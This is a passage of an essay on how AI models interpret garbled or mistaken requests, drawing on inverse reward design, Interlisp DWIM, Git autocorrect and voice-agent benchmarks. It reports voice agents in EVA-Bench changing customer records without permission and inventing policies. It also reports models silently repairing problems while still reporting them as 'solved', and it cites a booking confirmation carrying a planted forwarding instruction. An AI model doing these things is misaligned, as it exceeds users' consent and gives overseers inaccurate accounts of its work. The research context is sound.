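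Under another passage, the assistant does not have to follow instructions it suspects are mistaken. Together, the two passages imply that if the assistant has good reason to doubt that the user meant "Dana", it does not have to send her the contract, but this doubt does not permit it to send the contract to Dan.

OpenAI also gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user probably said exactly what they intended to say, so looking for a slip wouldn't help. The assistant has to notice that deleting files depends on an assumption about what the user wants.

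In a longer example, the user explicitly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover them, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. The assistant proposes something other than what the user said, but it asks before making the change.

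OpenAI doesn't want constant questions either, because users who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically. By default, the assistant should assume that users have the goals of "an average, reasonable human being" and mean well. If a speech recogniser outputs "How do I poach a bear?", both assumptions favor giving a recipe for poached pears.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet these targets. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one reason for spelling out defaults, which is that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. It adds that ambiguity becomes a more serious problem as models act more independently.

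The passages above come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the guidance on mistaken instructions. The August revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include the belief that ice can survive boiling.

### When the user didn't think of something

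The desktop example resembles a problem in robotics. Designers often give a robot a reward function, a formula that scores its behavior, and the robot tries to get the highest score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should treat this formula as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

In their example, Alice is designing a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. Her formula rewards short routes and penalises driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the formula doesn't properly penalise it. If the robot later meets lava and follows the formula literally, it may drive straight in.

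The proposed method infers the true goal with a version of Bayes' rule:

P(true goal | stated goal, setting) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, setting) × P(true goal)

The setting is the environment Alice had in mind. The last term is a prior over goals, and the term before it takes the place of the noise model. It assumes that Alice is more likely to state a goal if pursuing it in that setting would produce good results by the standard of her true goal:

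P(stated goal | true goal, setting) ∝ e^(*βV*)

*V* is the expected value, judged by the true goal, of the behavior that the stated goal would produce. The number *β* represents how good Alice is at writing formulas. If *β* is 0, her formula is no evidence of what she wants, and it becomes stronger evidence as *β* rises.

The setting had no lava, so a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would have led to the same routes. Alice's formula is therefore equally good evidence for both, and the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

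Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot handle this uncertainty by sampling possible true goals and choosing the route with the best worst-case result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 5 points for crossing the lava if lava is harmless and 1,000 if it isn't, and loses 8 for going around. If there is one chance in a thousand that lava is harmful, crossing loses about 6 points on average, so a robot that minimised its average loss would cross. A robot that considers the worst case goes around, provided its sample includes a goal that penalises lava.

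In simulations where 5% of the test map was lava, robots using this method reliably avoided the lava when they could identify each type of terrain directly. They did worse when they depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, and so could mistake lava for a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Both interpretations depend on why someone with a given aim would have chosen those words or that formula.

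Correcting a slip is different because the user who typed "Dana" had Dan in mind, so there is an intended message to recover, and the user can confirm it immediately. Alice wrote the formula she meant to write, but she may never have thought about lava, so a question about it might require her to make a new decision. A slip may also show up as a poor fit between the words and the context, whereas Alice's formula looked fine until the robot met something she hadn't considered.

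"Clean up my desktop" is closer to Alice's case. The user may have been thinking of forty old screenshots and forgotten that the only copy of their thesis is among them. Deleting everything might have been fine if there had been only screenshots. The thesis corresponds to the lava, and the assistant can find it only by looking at the files, because analyzing the sentence wouldn't reveal it.

Planning for the worst case can mean missing good outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. An equally cautious assistant would leave the screenshots where they were. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

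### A likely intention is not consent

One argument for repairing slips is that users can reasonably expect it. In conversation, people rely on their listeners to cope with small errors, and they would find it exhausting to proofread every remark. If someone asks for a translation into "Finish" and the assistant replies only that no such language exists, the user has to ask again. The case for repair is strong when the result is only text for the user to read, since a wrong guess usually wastes a few seconds.

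The case for following the inferred intention is weaker when the assistant spends money or contacts people, because permission then matters as well as understanding. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) distinguishes two checks that a system can make before an AI agent acts. The system can check whether the action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, and get a definite answer. It can also estimate whether the user wanted the action. Bhatia and Neuman argue that this can only be an estimate, because nobody can observe the user's intention, and later feedback may show only what the user was willing to tolerate.

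One example is Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google. It cryptographically ties a purchase to limits the user has approved, such as the amount, the merchant and the time. If a user approved an order for 51 chairs, the record could prove that they approved it, but not that they meant 51 rather than 15.

Their pessimism about feedback applies less to slips than to open-ended goals. A user who sees "51 chairs" on the screen will usually know at once whether the number is wrong, but getting the user to look before the order goes out is harder.

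*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, includes a rule that helps show which inferences go beyond the user's permission. An agent may use relevant information to fill in a missing detail but not to add an operation. If the user asks for their hotel's address, the agent can take it from the booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent should not follow it.

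By this rule, the assistant may supply the missing "to" in "Send the invoice the client", because the operation, the document and the recipient stay the same. Replacing Dana with Dan is harder to justify, since the user specified a recipient. Changing "I can now come on Friday" to "I can not come on Friday" reverses the message, even though only one letter changes. The size of an edit affects how likely a slip is, but it is a poor guide to how much permission the assistant needs to make the repair.

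Even a request without errors can leave the assistant's authority unclear. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The agent may have good reason to predict that the user would approve a particular ticket, but that isn't the same as having the user's approval.

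This objection also applies to the literal reading. If the user meant Dan, they haven't consented to sending the contract to Dana either. The objection therefore counts against acting on any seriously doubtful reading, including the literal one. The assistant can ask which person the user meant, or draft an email to Dan and leave it unsent.

Bhatia and Neuman likewise argue that the confidence a system needs should depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action. They also show that stopping isn't always safe. In their example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve an apartment, and the letting agency's software then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor halts the process, so the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate or accept the demand. Halting halfway may be worse than acting on either reading of a request, so an assistant with doubts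 about a word should raise them before the first irreversible step.

### Users unlike the majority

Another objection is that the assistant judges which messages are likely based mostly on other people. OpenAI's "average, reasonable human being" is a sensible guide to what most users mean, but a poor one for users with unusual names, dialects or wishes, such as the passenger whose name really is Jhon.

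An assistant's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an assistant always "corrects" the name of one user in a hundred and makes no other mistakes. If everyone sends the same number of requests, it gets 99% of them right, but that one user gets the wrong name every time. Random errors at the same 1% rate would be much easier to live with, because they wouldn't keep affecting the same person.

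Taking every word literally wouldn't fully solve this, because dictionaries also record how groups of people use words. An assistant whose dictionary lacked Indian English would have no literal reading for "prepone", and one with only the American sense of "bonnet" would think a British user asking about a car's bonnet meant a hat. Davidson's better reply is that hearers have different prior theories for different speakers and revise them as they learn more. The majority's habits are then only a starting point, and an assistant should give them less weight with each message from the user.

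This helps regular users more than new ones, who may encounter the error in their first message. For new users, the noise model protects requests like the sourdough speech, but not names that are one letter away from a common spelling. The assistant should keep the unusual spelling of such names, or at least show any change it proposes. If the user writes "Jhon is correct", the assistant should keep that spelling in later requests too.

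### Answering for the request

Other people may also hold a user responsible for the exact wording of a request. Suppose a purchasing officer asks for 51 chairs and the assistant orders 15 without saying so. If 51 was right, the officer has to explain a shortage caused by an order they never placed. If 15 was right, the delivery is correct, but an auditor will still find a purchase that doesn't match the request.

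In some tasks the exact words matter even when they contain mistakes. If an assistant tidies up a witness statement, the witness may end up signing a claim they didn't make.

The assistant can meet this objection by asking the user to approve its corrected version of the request. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system that shows the user the exact action and any consequences that need approval. A confirmation covers that action once, and the system has to ask again if the action or its consequences change. Answering a question about missing information doesn't count as approval, so a customer who gives a reason for cancelling an order still has to confirm the cancellation.

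With this procedure, an officer who confirms "Order 15 chairs" adopts it as their own request. The record should also keep the original message, so that anyone who checks it later can see what changed and who approved it.

Confirmation transfers responsibility fairly only if the user reads what they are confirming. Bhatia and Neuman cite research on security warnings to argue that too many prompts train people to approve them without thinking. An officer who has clicked through twenty harmless spelling corrections may approve the change from 51 to 15 without noticing it, and would then be formally responsible for a decision the assistant made. The assistant would do better to correct "attatched" without asking and save the confirmation for the number of chairs.

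## Acting, stating the assumption or asking

The assistant still has to decide what to do about the kitchen timer. It received "fifty", but because of the recipe on the screen, it gives fifteen minutes a probability of 70%. It can set the timer for fifteen minutes without comment (a silent repair), set it and say "fifteen minutes", ask which length the user wants, or decline to set a timer.

### When a question is worth its cost

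Let *p* be the probability of the best reading, *L* the loss if the assistant acts on that reading and is wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. An assistant that acts silently is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. An assistant that asks always pays *c*, but then acts correctly, assuming for now that it understands the answer. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

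Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance (*c*) and a wrong timer causes 10 (*L*). Acting silently then causes 0.30 × 10 = 3 units on average, so the assistant should ask. It should act only if *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.90 here. If *p* is 95%, acting on a hundred timer requests would produce about five wrong timers and 50 units of annoyance, while asking every time would produce 100 units.

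Saying "fifteen minutes" while setting the timer lowers *L*, because a user who wanted fifty can object at once. It doesn't change *p*, so if *L* falls to 2, the expected loss is 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Set fifteen minutes silently | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
| Set fifteen minutes and say so | 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Ask "Fifteen or fifty?" | 1 |
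| Decline, so that the user has to start again | 2 |

Stating the assumption only works if the user is listening. Suppose correcting the timer carries a loss of 1 and an uncorrected mistake still carries a loss of 10. Then *L* is 2 if the user catches eight mistakes in nine. If they catch fewer than about 74%, asking is better again.

Stating the assumption also helps when the assistant's probabilities are wrong. If the recipe is in a book the assistant can't see, saying "fifty minutes" at least gives the cook a chance to correct the assistant.

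The assistant can also mishear the answer to its question. If this happens with probability *e*, and the assistant acts on whatever it hears, the expected loss from asking is *c* + *e* × *L*. If *e* is 5%, the expected loss rises from 1 to 1.5, which is still lower than for a silent guess. If *e* is 20%, it rises to 3, the same as for a silent guess. "Do you mean a quarter of an hour?" is a better question than "Fifteen or fifty?" because the recogniser is less likely to confuse "yes" with "no" than "fifteen" with "fifty".

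So far, *L* has been the same for both mistakes, but an alarm that rings too early usually does less harm than one that rings after dinner has burned. Suppose *L* is 2 for an early alarm and 10 for a late one. With the better recogniser from the original example, the probability of fifteen minutes is only 32%. Silently setting fifty minutes would have an expected loss of 0.32 × 10 = 3.2, and silently setting fifteen would have an expected loss of 0.68 × 2 = 1.36. Asking would still be best, with a loss of 1. But if the user has left the room, the assistant should set the shorter timer, even though it probably isn't what they said.

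### When the user may not want anything

The rule is a simple case of an approach that Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied to LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing.

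Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then

value of acting = *p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

The values of asking and doing nothing have the same form, and the program picks whichever of the three options has the highest value. The values below are invented.

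| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if *p* is below one third, ask if it is between one third and 0.8, and act if it is above 0.8. The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be more certain before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves.

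A device that listens continuously may have to do nothing most of the time. In the living-room example, about one in five of the utterances that set off the device was a real request. At that rate, with these values, staying silent is better than asking a question.

A user who types a request clearly wants something, so declining is harder to justify. It can still be right when a mistake would be permanent and the user can't answer. Suppose the user is on a flight and the assistant is 90% sure that "Dana" in their request should be "Dan". Sending the contract to the wrong person would do 500 units of harm, and waiting until the user lands would do 5. Sending it to Dan has an expected harm of 50 (10% of 500), which is more than 5, so the assistant should wait.

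The assistant can still do part of the task while it waits for an answer. When a program is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't find a day and time in a message, it displayed the most relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, an assistant can write the email, attach the contract and leave the recipient blank.

Horvitz describes how LookOut worked but gives no figures for how often it chose well. The approach also needs values that are hard to measure, such as how annoying a question is, though rough estimates are often enough. In the timer example, asking is better than silently repairing the request whenever a wrong timer is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a question.

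### How people ask

People often interrupt one another with such questions. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) studied informal conversations between families and friends in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, it found 2,053 cases in which someone signaled a problem with what another person had just said, about one every 1.4 minutes. PARDON, the system that asks people to repeat misheard words, had to interrupt about seven times as often as that to get its best results in meetings.

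Most of the questions were of three types, which made up 92% of cases on average across the languages.

| Type | Example | For the timer |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry?" |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "How many minutes?" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "Fifteen minutes?" |

An open request is the easiest for the listener to make, but the speaker usually has to repeat everything. An offer takes the listener more effort, and the speaker can often just say "yes". People tended to choose the most specific question they could. On average, the question and its answer together were only about as long as the utterance that caused the problem.

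People asked open questions more often when they had reason to think they had missed a lot. The estimated probability that a question would be open was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% when there was noise, and 76% when the listener was also doing something else. If someone had already asked an open question and still had a problem, the probability that their next question would be open was 17%.

According to *Universal patterns for the "repair" of human communication discovered* (2015), the researchers hoped their findings would help computers behave more like people when they don't understand spoken instructions. An assistant that is unsure only about a number in a request could start by asking about that number. If it says "Sorry, I didn't understand", the user has to repeat the whole request without knowing which part to say more clearly.

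However, the most specific question isn't always the safest, because a distracted user can easily say "yes" to whatever the assistant suggests. "Fifteen minutes?" is good enough for a timer, but before sending a contract, the assistant might do better to have the user say the recipient's name, as with the Echo in Portland.

These figures suggest that people tolerate frequent questions when they are short and specific, at least from friends and relatives. They don't show how often an assistant should ask, because Dingemanse and colleagues counted only the problems that people raised. The count leaves out cases where listeners silently repaired a slip or let an unclear remark pass.

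### Corrections that go ahead unless the user objects

Software can also announce a correction and carry it out unless the user objects in time. DWIM ("Do What I Mean") worked this way in Interlisp, a Lisp programming system, as described in the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual.

DWIM acts when a program or command contains a name that the system doesn't recognise. To correct a misspelled function, it looks for a close match among the functions the user often uses and takes into account the mistakes they have been making, which gives it something like a prior and a noise model for that user. It also allows for a missed Shift key, which produces a 9 or a 0 instead of a parenthesis. In one example, a user types PRETTYPRNT, DWIM displays "=PRETTYPRINT", and the command runs.

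Users can choose between two modes. In trusting mode, DWIM makes most corrections immediately and reports them. In cautious mode, it asks first, but if the user doesn't reply within a set time, it usually makes the correction. It waits three times as long for an answer about a misplaced parenthesis as for one about a misspelling. A user who wants more time to think can press the space bar to stop the timer.

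DWIM's developers argued that a wrong correction did no harm, because the unrecognised name would have stopped the program and required the user to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could interrupt the program, undo the change and fix the mistake by hand. In terms of the rule, *L* was close to zero. They allowed one exception, a correction that started a destructive operation before the user could interrupt it, but said this had not happened yet.

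An assistant with access to files would eventually meet that exception. Suppose a user types "Delete backup_2", no such file exists, and the assistant picks the closest name and deletes backup_3. If it announces "Deleting backup_3" only as it deletes the file, the user still loses the file. DWIM has the same weakness, because even in cautious mode it corrects a misspelled function name in a typed command and runs the command without waiting for approval.

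Some corrections require DWIM to run part of a program a second time. It asks for permission first unless it can tell, using a list of functions that are safe to repeat, that doing so is safe. An assistant could use a similar list of actions that it may take on a guess, such as opening a document or searching a calendar.

DWIM also has the advantage of acting only when a command can't run as typed, so the user rarely meant it literally. Assistants usually lack this advantage. If a user types "Delete backup_2" but means a different file, and both files exist, the command runs without an error. An assistant that waits for an error message before questioning the request will delete the wrong file.

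Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files, lets users choose what happens when they mistype a command. If exactly one valid command is similar to what they typed, Git's documentation gives them these choices:

| Setting | What Git does after "git comit" |
|---|---|
| 0 (the default) | Shows the suggested command, "commit", but doesn't run it |
| "prompt" | Asks whether to run it |
| A number above 1 | Waits that many tenths of a second, then runs it |
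| "immediate" | Runs it at once |
| "never" | Neither shows nor runs it |

Scott Chacon, on the blog of the software company GitButler, thinks most people would find the "prompt" setting the most reasonable. *Git* (2022), a guide to these settings, gives an example of the question: "Run 'commit' instead [y/N]?" By convention, the capital N means that pressing Enter alone answers no. In DWIM's cautious mode, however, the default answer to a spelling correction is yes.

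In Git, a delay setting of 1 used to mean a tenth of a second. That is too short for anyone to read a message and stop the command, so announcing the repair was no better than making it silently. In the Git mailing list's *help* thread, developers discussed a change that made 1 mean "immediate" instead. One of them called using tenths of a second a mistake, because almost no other Git setting works that way.

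Git also uses the same setting for harmless and destructive commands, although the rule would treat them differently. Suppose we score the harm of asking a question as 1, of wrongly running a command that displays information as 2, and of wrongly running one that deletes files as 1,000. Git should then run the display command without asking if the correction is more than 50% likely to be right, but the deletion command only if it is more than 99.9% likely.

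Unlike DWIM, LookOut treated a lack of reply as a no. If the user ignored its question, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that was longer when the user was more likely to want help. Both defaults make sense, since a programmer whose program has stopped usually wants it to continue, while someone reading email may not want an appointment. An assistant that asks before sending a message or deleting a file should treat silence as a no, because the user may not have seen the question.

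### A rule for voice agents

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into a test of voice agents for customer and staff support. In its 213 scenarios, a simulated caller asks for help with flights, IT problems or personnel matters in healthcare. The agent can look things up and change records. Twelve systems attempted each scenario five times.

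Under their rule, an agent should clear up any ambiguity in what the caller wants, especially before it changes a record or does something irreversible. For a simple look-up, it needs to ask only if the look-up fails. This fits the calculation, because a look-up with the wrong booking code usually finds nothing and does little harm.

A look-up can replace a question. The instructions allow an agent to try swapping easily confused letters, such as "v" and "z", when a code doesn't work. If only one version matches a booking in the caller's name, the agent doesn't need to ask.

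The rule is stricter when there are signs of mishearing. If the transcript contains two versions of the same code, or the caller has said the agent read something back wrongly, the agent must resolve the doubt before it changes a record. Otherwise it gets the lowest rating, even if the code it used matches the latest version in the transcript. This seems right to me, since an agent that guesses correctly has still risked an error. Failing to read back a code that the transcript gives consistently is only a minor fault.

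The test also discourages unnecessary questions. A separate score falls if the agent asks for information the caller has already given, unless it asks again because it misheard.

Agents often had good reason to check. The best speech recogniser got nearly all the important names, codes and dates right, but the others got only 59–78% of them. At 78% accuracy, an agent should ask whenever a mistake would be more than about 4.5 times as bad as asking a question.

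A language model rated how well each agent kept to its instructions and to what it had learned during the call. It gave 43.5% of conversations the lowest of three ratings and 24.4% the highest. In 61% of conversations, the agent broke at least one policy, often by changing a record without the caller's explicit permission. These figures also include other faults, such as made-up policies, so they don't show how often an agent failed to ask when it should have.

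The model's ratings agreed with those of two linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. But the linguists had read explanations from several candidate models before giving their own ratings, which may have brought their ratings closer to the model's.

The table shows four of the systems. The second and third combine a speech recogniser with a language model, and the other two take in audio directly.

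| System | Tasks completed correctly | Conversations with a policy violation | Conversations that broke off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 69% | 1% |
| Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 61% | 3% |
| Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | 61% | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 35% | 88% | 3% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of its tasks correctly and broke a policy in 69% of its conversations, so it must have done both in at least four in ten conversations. A test that checked only the final state of the records would have missed these violations.

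The system with GPT-5.4 had the lowest violation rate, but more than a third of its conversations broke off. This may have lowered the rate, because an agent that stops responding early has fewer chances to break a policy.

The system stopped responding 381 times in 1,065 conversations. In 39% of those cases, or about one in seven of all conversations, the caller's last words were a short confirmation, such as "Yes, that's correct." Several other systems that used a separate speech recogniser had the same problem.

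For such a system, asking a question risks losing the call as well as taking a few seconds of the caller's time. Suppose the agent stops responding after one confirmation in ten, and we assign a penalty of 1 to asking, 10 to a lost call and 10 to a wrong change to the record. The expected penalty for asking is then 2 instead of 1, so the agent should ask only when it is less than 80% sure, rather than less than 90% as it would without the fault. Fixing the fault would be far better than asking less often, since the agent's policies may require confirmation however sure it is.

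The callers in this test were simulated, so the results can't show how many questions real customers would accept. The systems also used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may be better at judging when to ask.

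## Testing how an assistant handles garbled requests

To test whether an assistant repairs the right requests, a developer needs a record of what each user meant and must include some requests that need no repair. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one solvable and one made impossible by a changed value or assumption. The model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems and 14 of the 30 solvable ones. It rejected the solvable ones because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A test with only the impossible problems would have suggested that the model had some ability to spot flaws.

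### One set of matched requests

Suppose a user is preparing a workshop, and the assistant fills in an order form that the user will check before sending. The user types "chars", which could be "chairs" or "charts" with a letter missing. A char is also a fish related to salmon and trout.

| Version | What the assistant knows | Request received | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The room has no seats | Add 15 chairs for the workshop | Add 15 chairs without a question |
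| Garbled, one clear repair | The room has no seats | Add 15 chars for the workshop | Add 15 chairs and say so |
| Garbled, two live repairs | The user still needs both chairs and wall charts | Add 15 chars for the workshop | Ask "Chairs or charts?" |
| Odd but meant | The workshop teaches people to fillet fish | Add 15 chars for the workshop | Add 15 fish |

The last three requests are identical but need different responses, so no fixed habit works for all of them. An assistant that always changes "chars" to "chairs" handles only the first two versions correctly. One that always takes "chars" literally gets only the first and last right, and one that always asks about it gets only the first and third right.

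Other sets should cover missing small words, swapped numbers, unusual names and speech recognition errors. Some errors require different wording in the odd version. "Send the invoice the client", for example, has no sensible literal reading. The developer should then change as few words as possible, as Fascendini and colleagues did with their riddles. Some sets should also make a wrong guess more harmful. If the form goes straight to the supplier, the assistant should confirm "chairs" first in the second version.

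Several people should read every version before the developer uses it. If they disagree about what the user meant in the second version, that version doesn't have one clear repair.

### What to count

The test needs at least five measures:

- *Correct repairs* are the share of garbled requests with one clear repair that the assistant reads as the user meant them.
- *False repairs* are the share of clean and odd requests whose reading it changes.
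- *Silent repairs* are the share of its changed readings that it doesn't mention to the user.
- *Needless questions* are the share of requests with one clear reading on which it asks anyway.
- *Calibration* is the match between its confidence and its accuracy, so that readings it holds at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

An assistant could avoid needless questions by never asking anything, so the developer should also count how often it asks when two repairs are plausible. *When and What to Ask* (2026) similarly reports how often a model asks on vague tasks and how often it answers directly on clear ones. The content of the question matters too. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) counts wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions separately. "What color should the chairs be?" would be irrelevant in the third version, because the assistant still wouldn't know whether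 to order chairs.

To measure calibration, the developer can do a separate run in which the assistant gives the probability that each of its readings is right. The run is separate because asking for probabilities might prompt the assistant to look for errors. If it gives about 70% to 200 readings, around 140 should be right, though chance could put the number anywhere from about 127 to 153. If only 110 are right, the assistant is overconfident, and any rule that weighs the burden of asking a question against the harm of a mistake will make it ask too rarely. With only 30 readings, even 17 or 25 right would be compatible with good calibration, so this measure needs a large test.

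### Why false repairs need their own count

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are garbled. The assistant repairs 45 of them (90%) correctly and leaves the other five as they are. It also changes the reading of 19 of the 950 ungarbled requests (2%). Although it leaves 98% of ungarbled requests alone, 19 of its 64 changes, or about 30%, are wrong.

The share of wrong changes depends heavily on how many requests are garbled, even if the assistant behaves in exactly the same way.

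| Garbled requests in 1,000 | Correct repairs | False repairs | Share of changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 125 | about 113 | about 18 | 13% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 69% |

In the matched set, half of the requests are garbled, as in the top row. The developer should therefore report the rate for each version and then recalculate the total for the mix of requests that real users send. Calibration needs the same adjustment, because an assistant with sensible probabilities for ordinary use, where errors are fairly rare, would look too slow to suspect errors in the matched set.

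A real figure for the mix is hard to find. Roughly one prompt in eight has a typo in *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers wrote into their software, which corresponds to the second row. But those prompts aren't everyday requests, and many of the typos are probably harmless.

The researchers' search for typos illustrates false repair. They ran a spelling checker over the prompts and discarded capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989 suspected errors. Two of them checked a sample of 200 by hand and judged only 33–40% to be real, so software that corrected every suspected error would have been wrong more often than right.

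In the example with 50 garbled requests, repair still does more good than harm. The assistant misreads 24 requests (five garbled ones it missed and 19 sound ones it changed). Without repair, it would misread all 50 garbled requests. Repair would do more harm than good if the assistant changed more than about 4.7% of the sound requests.

Some tests of text correction already include error-free text. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of professional writing in Chinese, measures how many edits a system makes per 100 characters. One method using DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 on text that needed none, which is more than the 0.72 needed on the benchmark's texts with mixed errors.

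### What common scores leave out

Most tests with misspelled questions can't detect false repairs. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, allow a change to a question only if the expected answer stays the same. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps typos out of numbers for a similar reason. These precautions are sensible, but they mean a model never loses marks for ignoring an unexpected word.

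Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested changes that a model should not ignore. They took 50 programming problems, swapped words that reverse the task, such as "max" and "min", and gave the altered problems to six models from 2025. They then ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem. A program that passed had solved the original task, and they counted a failure as adapting to the change. Only 54% of the programs failed. The true rate of adaptation may be lower, since the models also failed roughly 8–15% of the unaltered problems, so some failures were probably ordinary bugs.

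Scores for nonsense detection have a different problem, which is that they can penalize useful replies. BullshitBench gives its top grade to a model that, in Arena's words, "declines to engage". Suppose the manager who asked about the half-life of a refund policy gets two replies. One only rejects the premise, while the other rejects it and suggests how often to review the policy. The second reply is more useful, but a judge could reasonably give it a lower grade because it still engages with the question.

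Separate labels would avoid this. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models notice when someone has swapped a word in their output. Its judges mark separately whether a reply flagged the odd word, whether it still gave the correct answer, and whether it derailed. A reply that flags the problem and then helps would get credit for both.

Silent repairs also need a separate label, and *One Scale, Four Texts* (Rovai and Rovai, 2026) provides a template for one. In its experiment, language models applied published rules for grading diabetic eye disease. Under the rules, some cases fit exactly one grade, some fit none, and some fit several. The models could answer "none" or "several", so giving a single grade to a case that fit none or several was a silent repair of the rules. The table shows the results when the models were told to apply the text exactly as written.

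| Model | Sound cases correct (of 45) | Silent repairs, no grade fits (of 13) | Silent repairs, several fit (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, no reasoning | 45 | 12 | 22 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reasoning | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 37 | 12 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning | 44 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 40 | 0 | 6 |

Qwen without reasoning would have ranked first on a test with only the sound cases, although it silently repaired most of the others. Describing the model in the prompt as an experienced grader raised silent repairs in the cases with several grades from 9 to 18 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 6 to 13 for Opus 5.5. These rates don't carry over to garbled requests, because a gap in a rulebook is different from a user's slip, but a developer should still test an assistant under the instructions it will have in use.

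Whether a repair is silent can depend on who reads the reply. In Yang and Wang's test, three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model named the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply would see the correction, but software that checked only the status would count the original problem as solved. Similarly, if an assistant mentions its correction to "chairs" in the chat but not on the order form, a colleague who sees only the form won't know that the assistant changed anything.

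People can also miss the message when they read a reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when someone looking for study material mentions a false statement. The replies averaged about 47 lines, with the objection in two or three of them. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after a reply that plainly rejected it, and 28.7% after one that objected indirectly. "I've added 15 chairs" is much easier to notice than an objection inside a long technical answer, but a test of stated assumptions should still include people who read the reply and then say what the assistant ordered.

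### Errors that people really make

Most of these tests use artificial errors, which can differ from real ones in kind and difficulty. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that translation models trained only on artificial errors did poorly on natural ones. The researchers also examined about 40 natural German errors by hand and found that 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Swapped keys were among the less common errors.

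Artificial typos can be made more realistic. Zhao and colleagues based theirs on keyboard layouts and on which hand types each letter. English readers judged 10.0 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 with random ones. Models also performed better on the realistic typos, so tests with random ones probably overstate how much typos hurt performance. In Korean, *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five types of artificial error with 729,755 real errors and found that the five types covered 96.2% of the real ones. A test could still use those types in different proportions from those found in real errors.

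Synthetic speech tends to be too easy a test. In *NoiseQA* (2021), the same recogniser got 17% of the words wrong when a synthetic voice read the questions and 31% when people did. The gap was proportionally much wider in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), where one recogniser had an error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech, partly because it had been trained on synthetic speech. Synthetic speech can also cause failures that human speech does not. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) cites earlier work in which this was true of 21–34% of the failures found with synthetic speech.

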